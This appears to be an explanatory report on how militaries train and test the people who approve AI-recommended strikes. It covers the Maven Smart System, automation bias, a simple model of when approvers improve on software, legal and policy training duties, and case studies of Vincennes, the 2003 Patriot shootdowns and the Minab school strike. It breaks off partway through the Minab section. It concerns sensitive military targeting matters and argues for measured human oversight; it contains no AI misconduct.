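# Training and testing the people who approve AI-assisted lethal force

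## Who approves the use of force, and what AI puts in front of them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find, rank and track possible targets. Much of this software is for decision support, meaning that it only gives a person information or recommendations, such as a proposed target. That person, the approver, decides whether an attack may go ahead. The approver might be a general with a list of buildings, a drone operator watching a truck, or an officer in a missile battery with the authority to engage. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) contrasts decision-support systems with autonomous weapon systems, which pick and attack targets without further human input once someone has switched them on.

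Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study of the software, opens with his statement. Critics doubt that having the final decision means much. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human may become a "passive approver" of whatever the system recommends. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from Israel's reported use of such systems that they can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told the US Congress much the same in September 2026. Cooper and the critics could all be right, because a human can make every final decision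 and still add nothing to it.

### From detection to strike

Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into four phases. First, leaders set the goals. Second, staffs identify and list targets and choose the means of attack. Third, a unit carries out the mission. Fourth, analysts assess the result. The unit uses force in the third phase, but the decision to use it often starts much earlier.

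Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) relays a more detailed description of the American process from Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate uses satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no-strike" lists of places such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets to the available munitions, and a lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of various strikes would be. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and the operations staff turns it into orders for units.

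Checking a target's identity and estimating the harm to civilians are separate jobs. Under the Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to all American commands, each combatant command (a headquarters responsible for operations in a region or a function) sets its own procedures for positive identification. The regional commander approves the no-strike list and should name one coordinator to manage it. Certified analysts estimate civilian harm at five levels, from an initial analysis to a casualty estimate. The 2015 revision reworded the analysts' first question to clarify that positive identification is not primarily their responsibility. The weakness of this division of labour is that a careful estimate of the harm around a building does little good if someone earlier in the process has misidentified the building.

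The lawyer advises and the commander decides, but several other people can still stop the attack. An analyst can reject the software's label, the no-strike coordinator can get a site protected, and the crew with the weapon can hold fire. How well these checks work depends partly on timing. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a 72-hour cycle for planned air strikes. Staffs develop and nominate targets between 60 and 36 hours before the day of execution, and then the list locks. They match weapons and aircraft to targets until about 18 hours before, and the detailed orders go out around 12 hours before. Much of the target list has been kept in spreadsheets and slides, with different copies at different headquarters. If new information moves a site from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner still working from yesterday's copy won't see the change.

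Targets that turn up unexpectedly go through a separate, faster process called dynamic targeting. Only a few aircraft stand by for it.

### Three approval jobs

A commander approving planned strikes sees a file on each target containing images and intelligence reports, a proposed weapon, an estimate of civilian harm and the lawyer's advice. The commander nominally has days to think, but the air tasking cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets at once. A commander who personally reviewed 300 of them in a twelve-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes for each. Vetoing a strike is easy, though, because it can't go ahead without the commander's approval.

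The operator of a remotely controlled weapon, such as an armed drone, works from live video, any labels the software draws on it, and what other people report over the radio or in chat. Drones have no special rules; in a letter published by the ACLU (2010), a Pentagon lawyer wrote that the military generally treats weapons fired by drones the same as weapons fired by other aircraft. The operator may have hours to watch a house, or only a few seconds to decide as a vehicle nears a crowded street. The operator vetoes a strike by not firing. With some laser-guided missiles, the crew can still steer the weapon away after launch, but they have only seconds to do so.

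A crew supervising a defensive system faces the opposite default, because in automatic mode doing nothing in effect approves the engagement. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that Patriot and Aegis, American air-defence systems in service since the 1980s, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when operators activate that mode. The crew sees tracks, the computer's running estimates of each object's position and heading, with a classification attached. To veto an engagement, somebody has to notice that a track looks wrong, decide, and override the system before it fires. The threat's speed limits the time for this. A missile closing at one kilometre a second from 100 kilometres away arrives in 100 seconds. Hesitation is also risky in a way that it isn't for the planning staff, because the crew may be the target. Under the Joint Staff's standing rules of engagement, unit commanders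 always keep the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent.

"A human in the loop" can mean someone who must approve an attack before it proceeds or someone who must step in to stop it in time, and practice at one of these tasks is poor preparation for the other.

### What Maven puts on the screen

The main American example of a decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to help analysts who could not keep up with drone video. A senior official told a conference that the Pentagon had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Since 1 October, the Marine Corps has offered accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands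 covered (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Some of those users do no targeting work, since the platform now also handles logistics and budgeting (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

The fullest public description of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Maven's computer-vision models label objects in satellite images and drone video, drawing a yellow box around anything that resembles a possible target. Human analysts remain responsible for validating the labels. Maven then places the detections on a single map with radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. In 2024 the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources. The project's founding director told an interviewer that before such software, analysts spent about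 97 percent of their time assembling the data.

In the Army's version, Maven helps staffs develop and prioritise targets, and for a chosen target an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user clicks on a detection, compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the effect, all in one interface. Approval comes in the middle of that sequence. Probasco (2024) watched the Army's 18th Airborne Corps develop the system, and *Building the Tech Coalition* describes a digital workflow that carries a request from the intelligence analyst to the chain of command, then to the firing unit and back to analysts who examine the damage.

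Staff can also use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to question the data in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. It is less clear how much these models shape targeting. Defense One describes Anthropic's model Claude as an interface that helps the other parts of Maven work together and does not itself recommend targets, but a former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS says such models help analysts read an enemy's intent. After a dispute with Anthropic in 2026, the Pentagon told its vendors to remove Claude from their military products. An approver may therefore be using the same interface with a different model, which makes different kinds of errors.

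All this has made targeting much faster. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that Maven and a companion data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. He said the systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also reported that the time needed to synchronise targeting across Central Command fell from weeks to hours, which is probably a better guide to how much faster the whole chain became. CSIS puts the number of targets in the first 24 hours at more than 1,000, or about one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long any approver had, because many people work in parallel and staffs develop some targets long in advance.

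Probasco found that the 18th Airborne Corps could match the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Probasco also found that Army leaders wanted firing units to make a thousand good decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. At that rate, if all 20 people in such a cell did nothing but make decisions, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

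Sources disagree about whether the decisions are better. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgement. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that its introduction reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Project Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that language models had raised the system's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check was quietly eroding. Defense One draws a similar lesson from the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. A rise in civilian deaths does not by itself show that the software is at fault, since the number of strikes can rise at the same time. But the Pentagon's own figures cover users, targets and hours, and include no error rate. Without one, the optimistic view rests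 mostly on the hope that people will make good use of the time they save.

### Following the machine and overruling it

In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes between AI that supports the "kill chain" and AI that controls it. The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. His distinction is about authority, and an approver who keeps full authority can still leave the judgement to the AI.

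Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy or the other evidence warrants. It leads to errors of commission and omission. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a commander approves a strike on a clinic that the system has labeled a command post. In an omission error, the person fails to notice or act on something because the system gave no alert, as when nobody sees a family in a courtyard because the system didn't highlight them on the screen.

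The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a system's advice even when it is good enough to follow. Training should produce calibrated reliance, where people follow the system when it is likely to be right and overrule it when it is likely to be wrong.

| | Approver follows the advice | Approver rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | Correct reliance | Good advice wasted; as a habit, algorithm aversion |
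| **System wrong** | Commission error | Correct override |

When a crew has the system in automatic mode, letting the engagement run counts as following the system. Omission errors fit the grid only if the absence of an alert counts as advice that nothing is there.

Early Maven produced cases for both rows. During a live American raid, according to Lawfare, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Yet its detections were wrong more than half the time. Special operators in Somalia had earlier disconnected the software because they found it useless, and it's hard to call that aversion when the advice was so poor.

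An approver can wrongfully approve a strike even when the software makes no error. The truck in the yellow box may be correctly labeled as military, for example, but parked beside a full school bus. An approval is wrongful if the information available at the time did not justify it under the law or the rules of engagement.

An approver is worth having if the person and the machine together make better decisions than either would alone. Accepting the machine's advice about as often as it is right is not enough. If a system is right in 90 of 100 cases and an approver accepts 90 percent of its advice at random, the pair gets 82 right, compared with 90 if the approver had accepted everything.

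Let *a* be the share of the system's recommendations that are right, *c* the share of wrong ones that the approver catches, and *r* the share of right ones that the approver rejects. For yes-or-no decisions, the approver and the system together are right in a share *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*c* of cases. They do better than the system alone only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *ar*. If the system is right 90 percent of the time, *c* has to be more than nine times *r*.

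That standard is hard to meet. An approver who would get 85 of the 100 cases right unaided might catch six of the system's ten errors but also reject nine of its ninety good recommendations. Together they would get 87 cases right, which is more than the approver alone but fewer than the system's 90.

The result changes when the two kinds of error are weighted differently, as they must be in this work. Suppose the software recommended a strike in all 100 cases. Following every recommendation would have produced ten wrongful attacks, while the person and software together produce four and miss nine lawful targets. If a wrongful attack counts as more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed lawful target, the pair does better than the software alone. Somebody has to set that weight before the test starts. Somebody also has to run the same 100 cases with the software switched off, so that the person's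 unaided decisions can be weighted the same way.

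## What laws and military rules require of an approver's training

Every state has to teach its armed forces the law of armed conflict, but no treaty requires it to teach an approver how targeting software goes wrong. A few national rules and political pledges call for similar training, but none publicly sets a score the approver has to reach.

### The duty to teach the law

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 require states to include the conventions in military instruction, in peacetime as well as in war. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which the United States and Türkiye have not joined, also requires commanders to make sure their subordinates know their obligations, to a degree that matches each person's responsibility. By that standard, a general who signs off target lists needs to know more law than a rifleman. The protocol also requires states to provide legal advisers to counsel commanders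 on the law and on how to teach it.

This duty applies whatever tools the approver uses, as does the protocol's rule that whoever plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. A commander must do the same verification for a target labeled by software as for one marked in pencil on a map. But an approver could know the rule and still not know that the software tends to confuse, for example, water tankers with fuel trucks.

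Treaty law offers a precedent for a more specific duty. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has separate protocols for weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Its amended protocol on mines and booby traps requires states to give personnel training that matches their duties under the protocol. This requirement is binding, but the protocol sets no syllabus or test.

### Rules for weapons and rules for AI

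Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, and the revised version was still in effect in 2026. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions.

Designers of weapons covered by the directive must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in any decision to use force. Operators and commanders must have and use adequate training to understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and the training must be reviewed periodically. "Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A 2018 American government paper explained that the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

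The directive requires a system to be tested again if its operating state changes, for example because it has learned from new data, but it does not require the system's operators to retrain or be retested when this happens. The display has to be readily understandable only to trained operators, so whether they can understand it depends largely on their training.

The directive covers autonomous weapons and also semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that a human has selected. It excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided ones, and systems that are not weapons. Its coverage of the three approval jobs is therefore uneven. It clearly covers the crew supervising an air-defence battery in automatic mode, but it may not cover a drone operator firing a laser-guided missile. It does not cover a commander's approval of a target list from a decision-support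 system such as Maven, although it may cover a weapon that later strikes one of those targets.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, comes much closer to what an approver needs. States that endorse it agree that they should train personnel who "use or approve the use" of military AI. The training should teach them enough about a system's capabilities and limits to make judgements that fit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration expressly counts decision-support systems as military AI. It is voluntary and does not legally oblige the states that endorse it to provide this training.

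The UK has put similar ideas into JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, an internal Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024. It applies to AI throughout British defence, including software that proposes targets. It puts into practice the ministry's ethical principles for AI, one of which requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of an AI system and its outputs. Each major defence organisation has a senior officer responsible for applying the rules. The organisations largely decide for themselves what counts as appropriate understanding and how to test for it.

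### The UN text of 2026

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems. In 2023 the group agreed that human operators need adequate training, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. On 4 September 2026 it adopted a final report containing "a set of elements" for a possible future instrument.

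The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a December draft, would have states ensure "appropriate guidance, training and instructions" for operators and people in the responsible chain of command, so that they understand the weapon's capabilities, limits and likely effects. Including the chain of command is useful because it covers the officer who authorises an attack as well as the person at the console. A separate item called for measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". Since the draft did not tie that item to training, a state could treat automation bias as a matter of screen design and leave it out of training.

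The draft still included measures against automation bias on 3 September, when Peru's delegate defended them in the debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). But Chile regretted that the draft no longer required the systems to be explainable. This matters for training because an instructor will struggle to teach people when to distrust a system if nobody can find out why it makes mistakes.

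Delegates also disagreed about how firm the text should be. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 civil society groups, told the meeting that states could read the measures for human control as options to choose from. Sri Lanka objected to the words "as feasible" in a paragraph on human judgement because they could turn a legal duty into an operational preference. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on the last day that the elements create no new legal obligations and that "must" refers only to obligations each state already has. On that reading, the report gives no state a new duty to train approvers.

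The next step was the CCW's Review Conference in November. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the September text as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, a view many governments shared. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but the CCW works by consensus.

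Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that at around two in the morning of 21 November, the proposed mandate was to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to those words, and by half past three they were gone. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. A binding international duty to train the users of autonomous weapons is therefore some way off.

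### Approvers of recommended targets

Even a treaty built on the September text might not cover most users of decision-support systems. The text describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that this wording could be very broad. In a network of sensors, software and weapons, the component that finds the target may change from one attack to the next, and any component able to contribute might fall under the definition. Targeting software could therefore be covered if it feeds a weapon that can attack by itself. A list of recommended targets that a commander must sign before a piloted aircraft takes off does not fit the definition.

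| Instrument | Legal force | Does it cover approvers of recommended targets? | Training it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I | Binding on parties | Yes, whatever software they use | The law of armed conflict |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the Pentagon | Not for the recommendation itself | Capabilities and limits of the weapon's autonomy |
| Political Declaration | Voluntary | Yes | Capabilities and limits of the AI; automation bias |
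| JSP 936 | Binding within the UK Ministry of Defence | Yes | Appropriate understanding of the system and its outputs |
| UN expert group's elements | Not binding | Mostly not | In the December 2025 draft, guidance and training for operators and the chain of command |

Blanchard and Bruun point out that when an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target, an attack can follow immediately, whereas a decision-support system does harm only if a human acts on its mistake. The approver is therefore a safeguard that the autonomous weapon lacks, but the rules written for weapons don't require anyone to train the approver. Suppose a commander approves a strike on a clinic that the software has mislabelled, and a pilot drops an ordinary bomb on it. No autonomous weapon has taken part, yet the commander needed training in how the software fails as much as a battery crew would have.

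Blanchard and Bruun write that governments could add decision-support systems to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach. A training authority doesn't need to wait for governments to choose, since the weapons rules don't stop it from applying the same standard to approvers who use either kind of system.

### What a training duty can achieve

Governments that oppose new treaty limits generally rely on existing law and on each state's own measures to apply it. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records that, at a preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate described human control as important for complying with the law but wanted states to choose its forms and methods. American policy likewise permits autonomous weapons subject to review, rather than banning them as a class, and relies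 on design, testing and training to keep human judgement in their use. If states rather than treaties decide how people control these systems, much of the protection for civilians depends on how well each state trains those people.

This position has practical advantages. A state can start training people now, without anyone else's consent, and can adapt the course when the software changes. Training can also reach approvers not covered by the treaty that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes. That treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then returns to civilian use. An autonomous weapon that still treats the bus as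 a target may hit civilians. The proposed restriction would prevent an autonomous weapon from targeting the bus, but it would not apply to a commander who approves the same bus from a list.

In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have put safeguards in place. The moratorium would cover commanders as well. Human Rights Watch argues that legal judgement needs training, information, time and procedures together, and that AI can undermine each. Training cannot create more time, and it may not supply missing information. If the data behind a recommendation are bad and the screen gives no sign of it, even a well-trained approver has no way to test the information they are applying the law to. Human Rights Watch also criticises the Political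 Declaration and similar pledges for abstract language about "responsibility" that risks obscuring the duties states already have.

The critics are right that a duty to train is weak protection if nobody measures the result. It may even do harm, by letting a government point to a course certificate after a wrongful approval. But a moratorium looks unlikely soon, because the major military powers would not even agree to negotiate about autonomous weapons. The two sides disagree partly about a factual question: how many of a system's wrong recommendations a trained person catches under working conditions. A training duty is worth a lot if trained people catch most of them, but the case for limits on use becomes much stronger if they catch only about as many as untrained people do.

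### Who sets the standard in the United States

The American armed services traditionally organise, train and equip their own forces. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command that would have "service-like authorities" (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Depending on what those authorities include, the command might set common training standards for people who operate drones and other robotic weapons.

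It is not settled whose standards will apply to the people who approve targets. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that set 4 December as the date for directing the services on career fields and ratings (enlisted job specialities) for robotics. The Pentagon is to confer with Congress about the Autonomous Warfare Command's authorities by the end of the year, and the command is to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission concerns unmanned capabilities. Unless someone widens that mission, a staff officer or commander who approves targets from Maven would probably stay under the standards of their own service or regional command, and a drone operator looking at the same target might fall under different ones.

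### What a training authority has to decide for itself

Because the standards are vague, two approvers who took the same course could both count as trained under every instrument in the table, yet differ greatly in how many wrong recommendations they catch. If a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong, an approver who catches 30 of the wrong ones lets 70 through, while one who catches 90 lets 10 through. American forces already certify the analysts who estimate civilian harm, so a formal standard for a targeting job would not be new to them.

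The public rules leave at least these questions to whoever runs the training:

- Who needs it? The authority should list the posts, including deputies and night-shift stand-ins, and separate people who must approve an attack from people who must step in to stop one.
- How many hours, and on what? A minimum makes sense for practice on the version of the software that the approver will actually use. Hours show attendance, so they shouldn't replace a test.
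- What is the pass mark? It needs two numbers: the share of planted errors (wrong recommendations that examiners put in on purpose) that the approver catches, and the share of good recommendations that the approver rejects. With only the first number, a candidate could pass by rejecting everything.
- Which errors mean failure whatever the total score? Approving a strike on a protected hospital might be one. Examiners need to write the list before they see any results.
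- How soon must the approver retest? The authority should fix an interval, and a shorter one for people who have been away from the job.
- Which software changes trigger a new test? A replacement language model, a new type of sensor or a different way of showing confidence could each change the errors that reach the screen.
- Who certifies? An examiner from the approver's own unit has a reason to pass people when the unit is short of them. An examiner from outside the chain of command has less of one.
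- What happens after a failure? Someone has to have the power to suspend the approver's authority, and any commander who overrides the suspension should have to sign for it.
- Who sees the results? Legislators and investigators can't judge a training programme from the number of people who completed it. They need pass rates, error rates and the number of waivers.

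## Working out what to teach from past mistaken attacks

An authority that has to write its own standard first needs to know which skills to test. Trainers usually identify these through task analysis, which means breaking a job into its decisions and working out what a person needs to get each one right. Mistaken attacks are useful for this because investigators have often reconstructed what the people involved saw and how they interpreted it.

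### From decisions to a syllabus

For each decision, the analyst lists the cues it depends on, the errors people are likely to make, and the skill that would prevent each one. A cue is information that should affect the decision, such as an aircraft's height or the date of a photograph.

Analysts can find most of the decisions an approver must make in doctrine, but few of the cues for making them. An instruction to confirm a target's identity, for example, doesn't tell a newcomer what to look at. So analysts also watch approvers at work and ask experienced ones what made them hesitate in hard cases and what a novice would have missed.

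| Decision | Cue needed | Likely error | Skill that prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the object what the label says it is? | The image or radar reading behind the label | Accepting the label because it fits the mission | Comparing a label with the raw evidence |
| Is the information still true? | The date of the newest observation | Taking the date of the file for the date of the evidence | Tracing a record back to its source |
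| Are civilians present? | A recent search for signs of civilian use | Reading "none recorded" as "none there" | Telling an empty search result from a search that nobody made |
| Is an approaching aircraft attacking? | Changes in its height, speed and heading | Fitting the numbers to an expected attack | Reading a trend under stress |
| Can the decision wait? | The last moment at which a shot would still work | Firing at the first opportunity | Working out how much time is left |
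| What happens if nobody acts? | The system's mode and the weapon's status | Assuming the system will wait for an order | Predicting what the system will do next |

Each post needs its own version of the training. A ship's crew may need to read altitude trends within minutes, but a commander who signs lists of buildings has little use for practice at that. Examiners can use the errors from past attacks to decide what to plant in a test. Reviewing the cues can also show where the screen needs to change, since no course can teach people to notice a cue that the screen never displays.

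### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft, and its route took it towards the ship, which was fighting Iranian gunboats. About seven minutes passed between take-off and the missile launch.

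The ship's Aegis air-defence system tracked the airliner correctly. A Navy investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty later reviewed the system's recordings, which show an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian identification code. Shortly before the launch it was at about 12,000 feet and still climbing, but the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

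Their belief began with a real signal, a military identification code that the crew associated with F-14s. It probably came from a different aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because the operator who picked it up had left the equipment set to the airfield's range while the airliner flew on. After someone called out a possible F-14, crew members reported that the aircraft was descending, although the altitude readings on their consoles were rising. Fogarty's report called this "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort what they see to fit the event they expect.

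Captain Will Rogers, the approver, acted on what the crew told him. One officer warned that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers acknowledged the warning. But the aircraft did not answer the ship's radio calls and kept coming, so Rogers authorised the launch. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

The common description of the Vincennes crew as having overridden a correct machine is broadly right, but the ship's displays made it hard to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The large displays did not show altitude, so an operator had to read it off a small numerical display and compare successive values in their head. Roberts and Dotterway's *The Vincennes Incident* (1995) raises another possibility. The ship's track number for the airliner changed during the encounter, and the old number went to an American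 attack aircraft that was descending. Anyone who typed in the old number would have seen accurate data about the wrong aircraft, so some of the crew who reported a descent may have been reading their displays correctly.

The Navy had designed Aegis mainly to protect fleets from mass attack by Soviet aircraft and missiles on the open ocean. Commanders had also prepared the crew for dangers in the Gulf, where an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in May 1987, killing 37 sailors. Stark had not fired in its own defence. Intelligence officers had warned of F-14s at Bandar Abbas and of a possible attack around the Fourth of July. All of this prepared the crew to recognise an attack, but they seem to have had much less practice at recognising an airliner during a gunfight.

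Drills can make this worse, because a crew that meets only attackers in the simulator learns too high a base rate, which is the share of examined candidates that are lawful targets. The Navy responded to the disaster with years of research into how crews make decisions under stress, and much of today's team training grew out of that research.

The most useful lesson for an approver is to ask for specific readings, because a general question like "What is it doing?" invites an interpretation. A captain who asks for an aircraft's altitude now and again in ten seconds gets two numbers to compare, even if everyone else in the room is sure that they are under attack.

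### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Fifteen years later, the crews of American Patriot batteries believed their system when it was wrong. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both people aboard. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's emissions, so the battery appeared to be the target. The battery's crew tried to identify the aircraft electronically but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had lost power. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

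A British board of inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. It also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew were fully trained, but their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It focused on generic threats and gave little attention to the threats they would meet in Iraq or to spotting false alarms.

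One cue might have helped even with only a minute to decide. An anti-radiation missile usually needs an aircraft to launch it, and the Iraqi air force wasn't flying. A crew that had practised asking where a missile could have come from would have had some reason to doubt the label, though this is easier to see in hindsight than when the battery seems to be seconds from destruction.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time nobody seems to have decided to shoot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, describes how the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because several radars were interfering with one another. An officer ordered the launchers brought to "ready" as a precaution. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as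 the launchers were ready. The officer had believed a wrong classification and had also failed to foresee that the order would cause the battery to fire.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's record in the war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. It also shot down two friendly aircraft. That is about one shootdown per 20,000 sorties, but it also means that two of Patriot's eleven targets, or 18 percent, were friendly. A system can therefore be right almost all the time and still be dangerous to obey. Because hostile missiles were so rare compared with friendly aircraft, a crew that thinks only about the rate per sortie will trust a missile label far more than it should.

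After the war the Army asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since its early days, to find out what had gone wrong on the human side. Hawley criticised the Army for automating Patriot's operation without thinking through what was left for the crew to do, and he was just as critical of the training. Crews practised responding to a certain symbol with a certain sequence at the console, and they became quick and accurate at it. Nobody taught them to judge whether the symbol warranted that response, and by Hawley's account they did not learn about weaknesses that testers had already seen in the classification software. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect a fully automatic one.

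There is good reason to keep drilling crews to fire quickly. When a real anti-radiation missile is on its way, a crew that stops to deliberate may die, and a heavy missile attack would leave no time to discuss each track. But these drills only cover situations in which shooting is correct. Crews also need to rehearse holding fire, which includes knowing the last moment at which a shot would still work and what to check before then. If the battery that shot down the Tornado had used more of the minute it had, the system might well have corrected the label.

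### The school in Minab: what is established

The third case is a planned strike. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian state media reported 168.

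The school building had once been military. It stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) takes these details from Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images. Just Security writes that by February 2026, publicly available images showed that the building was in civilian use, and the school had had an online presence for years.

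The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although there is little doubt that the missiles were American. Admiral Cooper, the commander who had promised that humans would always make the final decision, told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose". Lotz (2026) reports both statements in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*.

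In findings published in September, the UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. It ruled out both an errant missile and spillover from an attack on the base next door (Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* summarises the reasoning). This matters for training because it means the missiles went where somebody had decided to send them, which rules out an error in delivery.

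The mission also found that the United States had failed in its duty to verify the target. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the investigators called the conduct reckless, not just negligent, because the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

The White House and the State Department rejected the report. The mission uses the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and American officials did not respond to its requests for information or a meeting. Its findings about the building and the missiles are therefore stronger than its findings about what anyone in an American headquarters knew.

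Even the intelligence behind the attack is hard to establish. AsiaOne reports that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission as citing civil society organisations' view that outdated intelligence was the most likely explanation. Both could be true, since a planner might have had an old record of the building and a new report about a person. But they would call for different checks, because a recent photograph can show a playground but not whether a particular officer is indoors.

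### What officials told reporters about Minab

Most of what the public knows about the decision itself comes from people involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry who spoke to Bloomberg for a September 2026 investigation. Other outlets have repeated their accounts.

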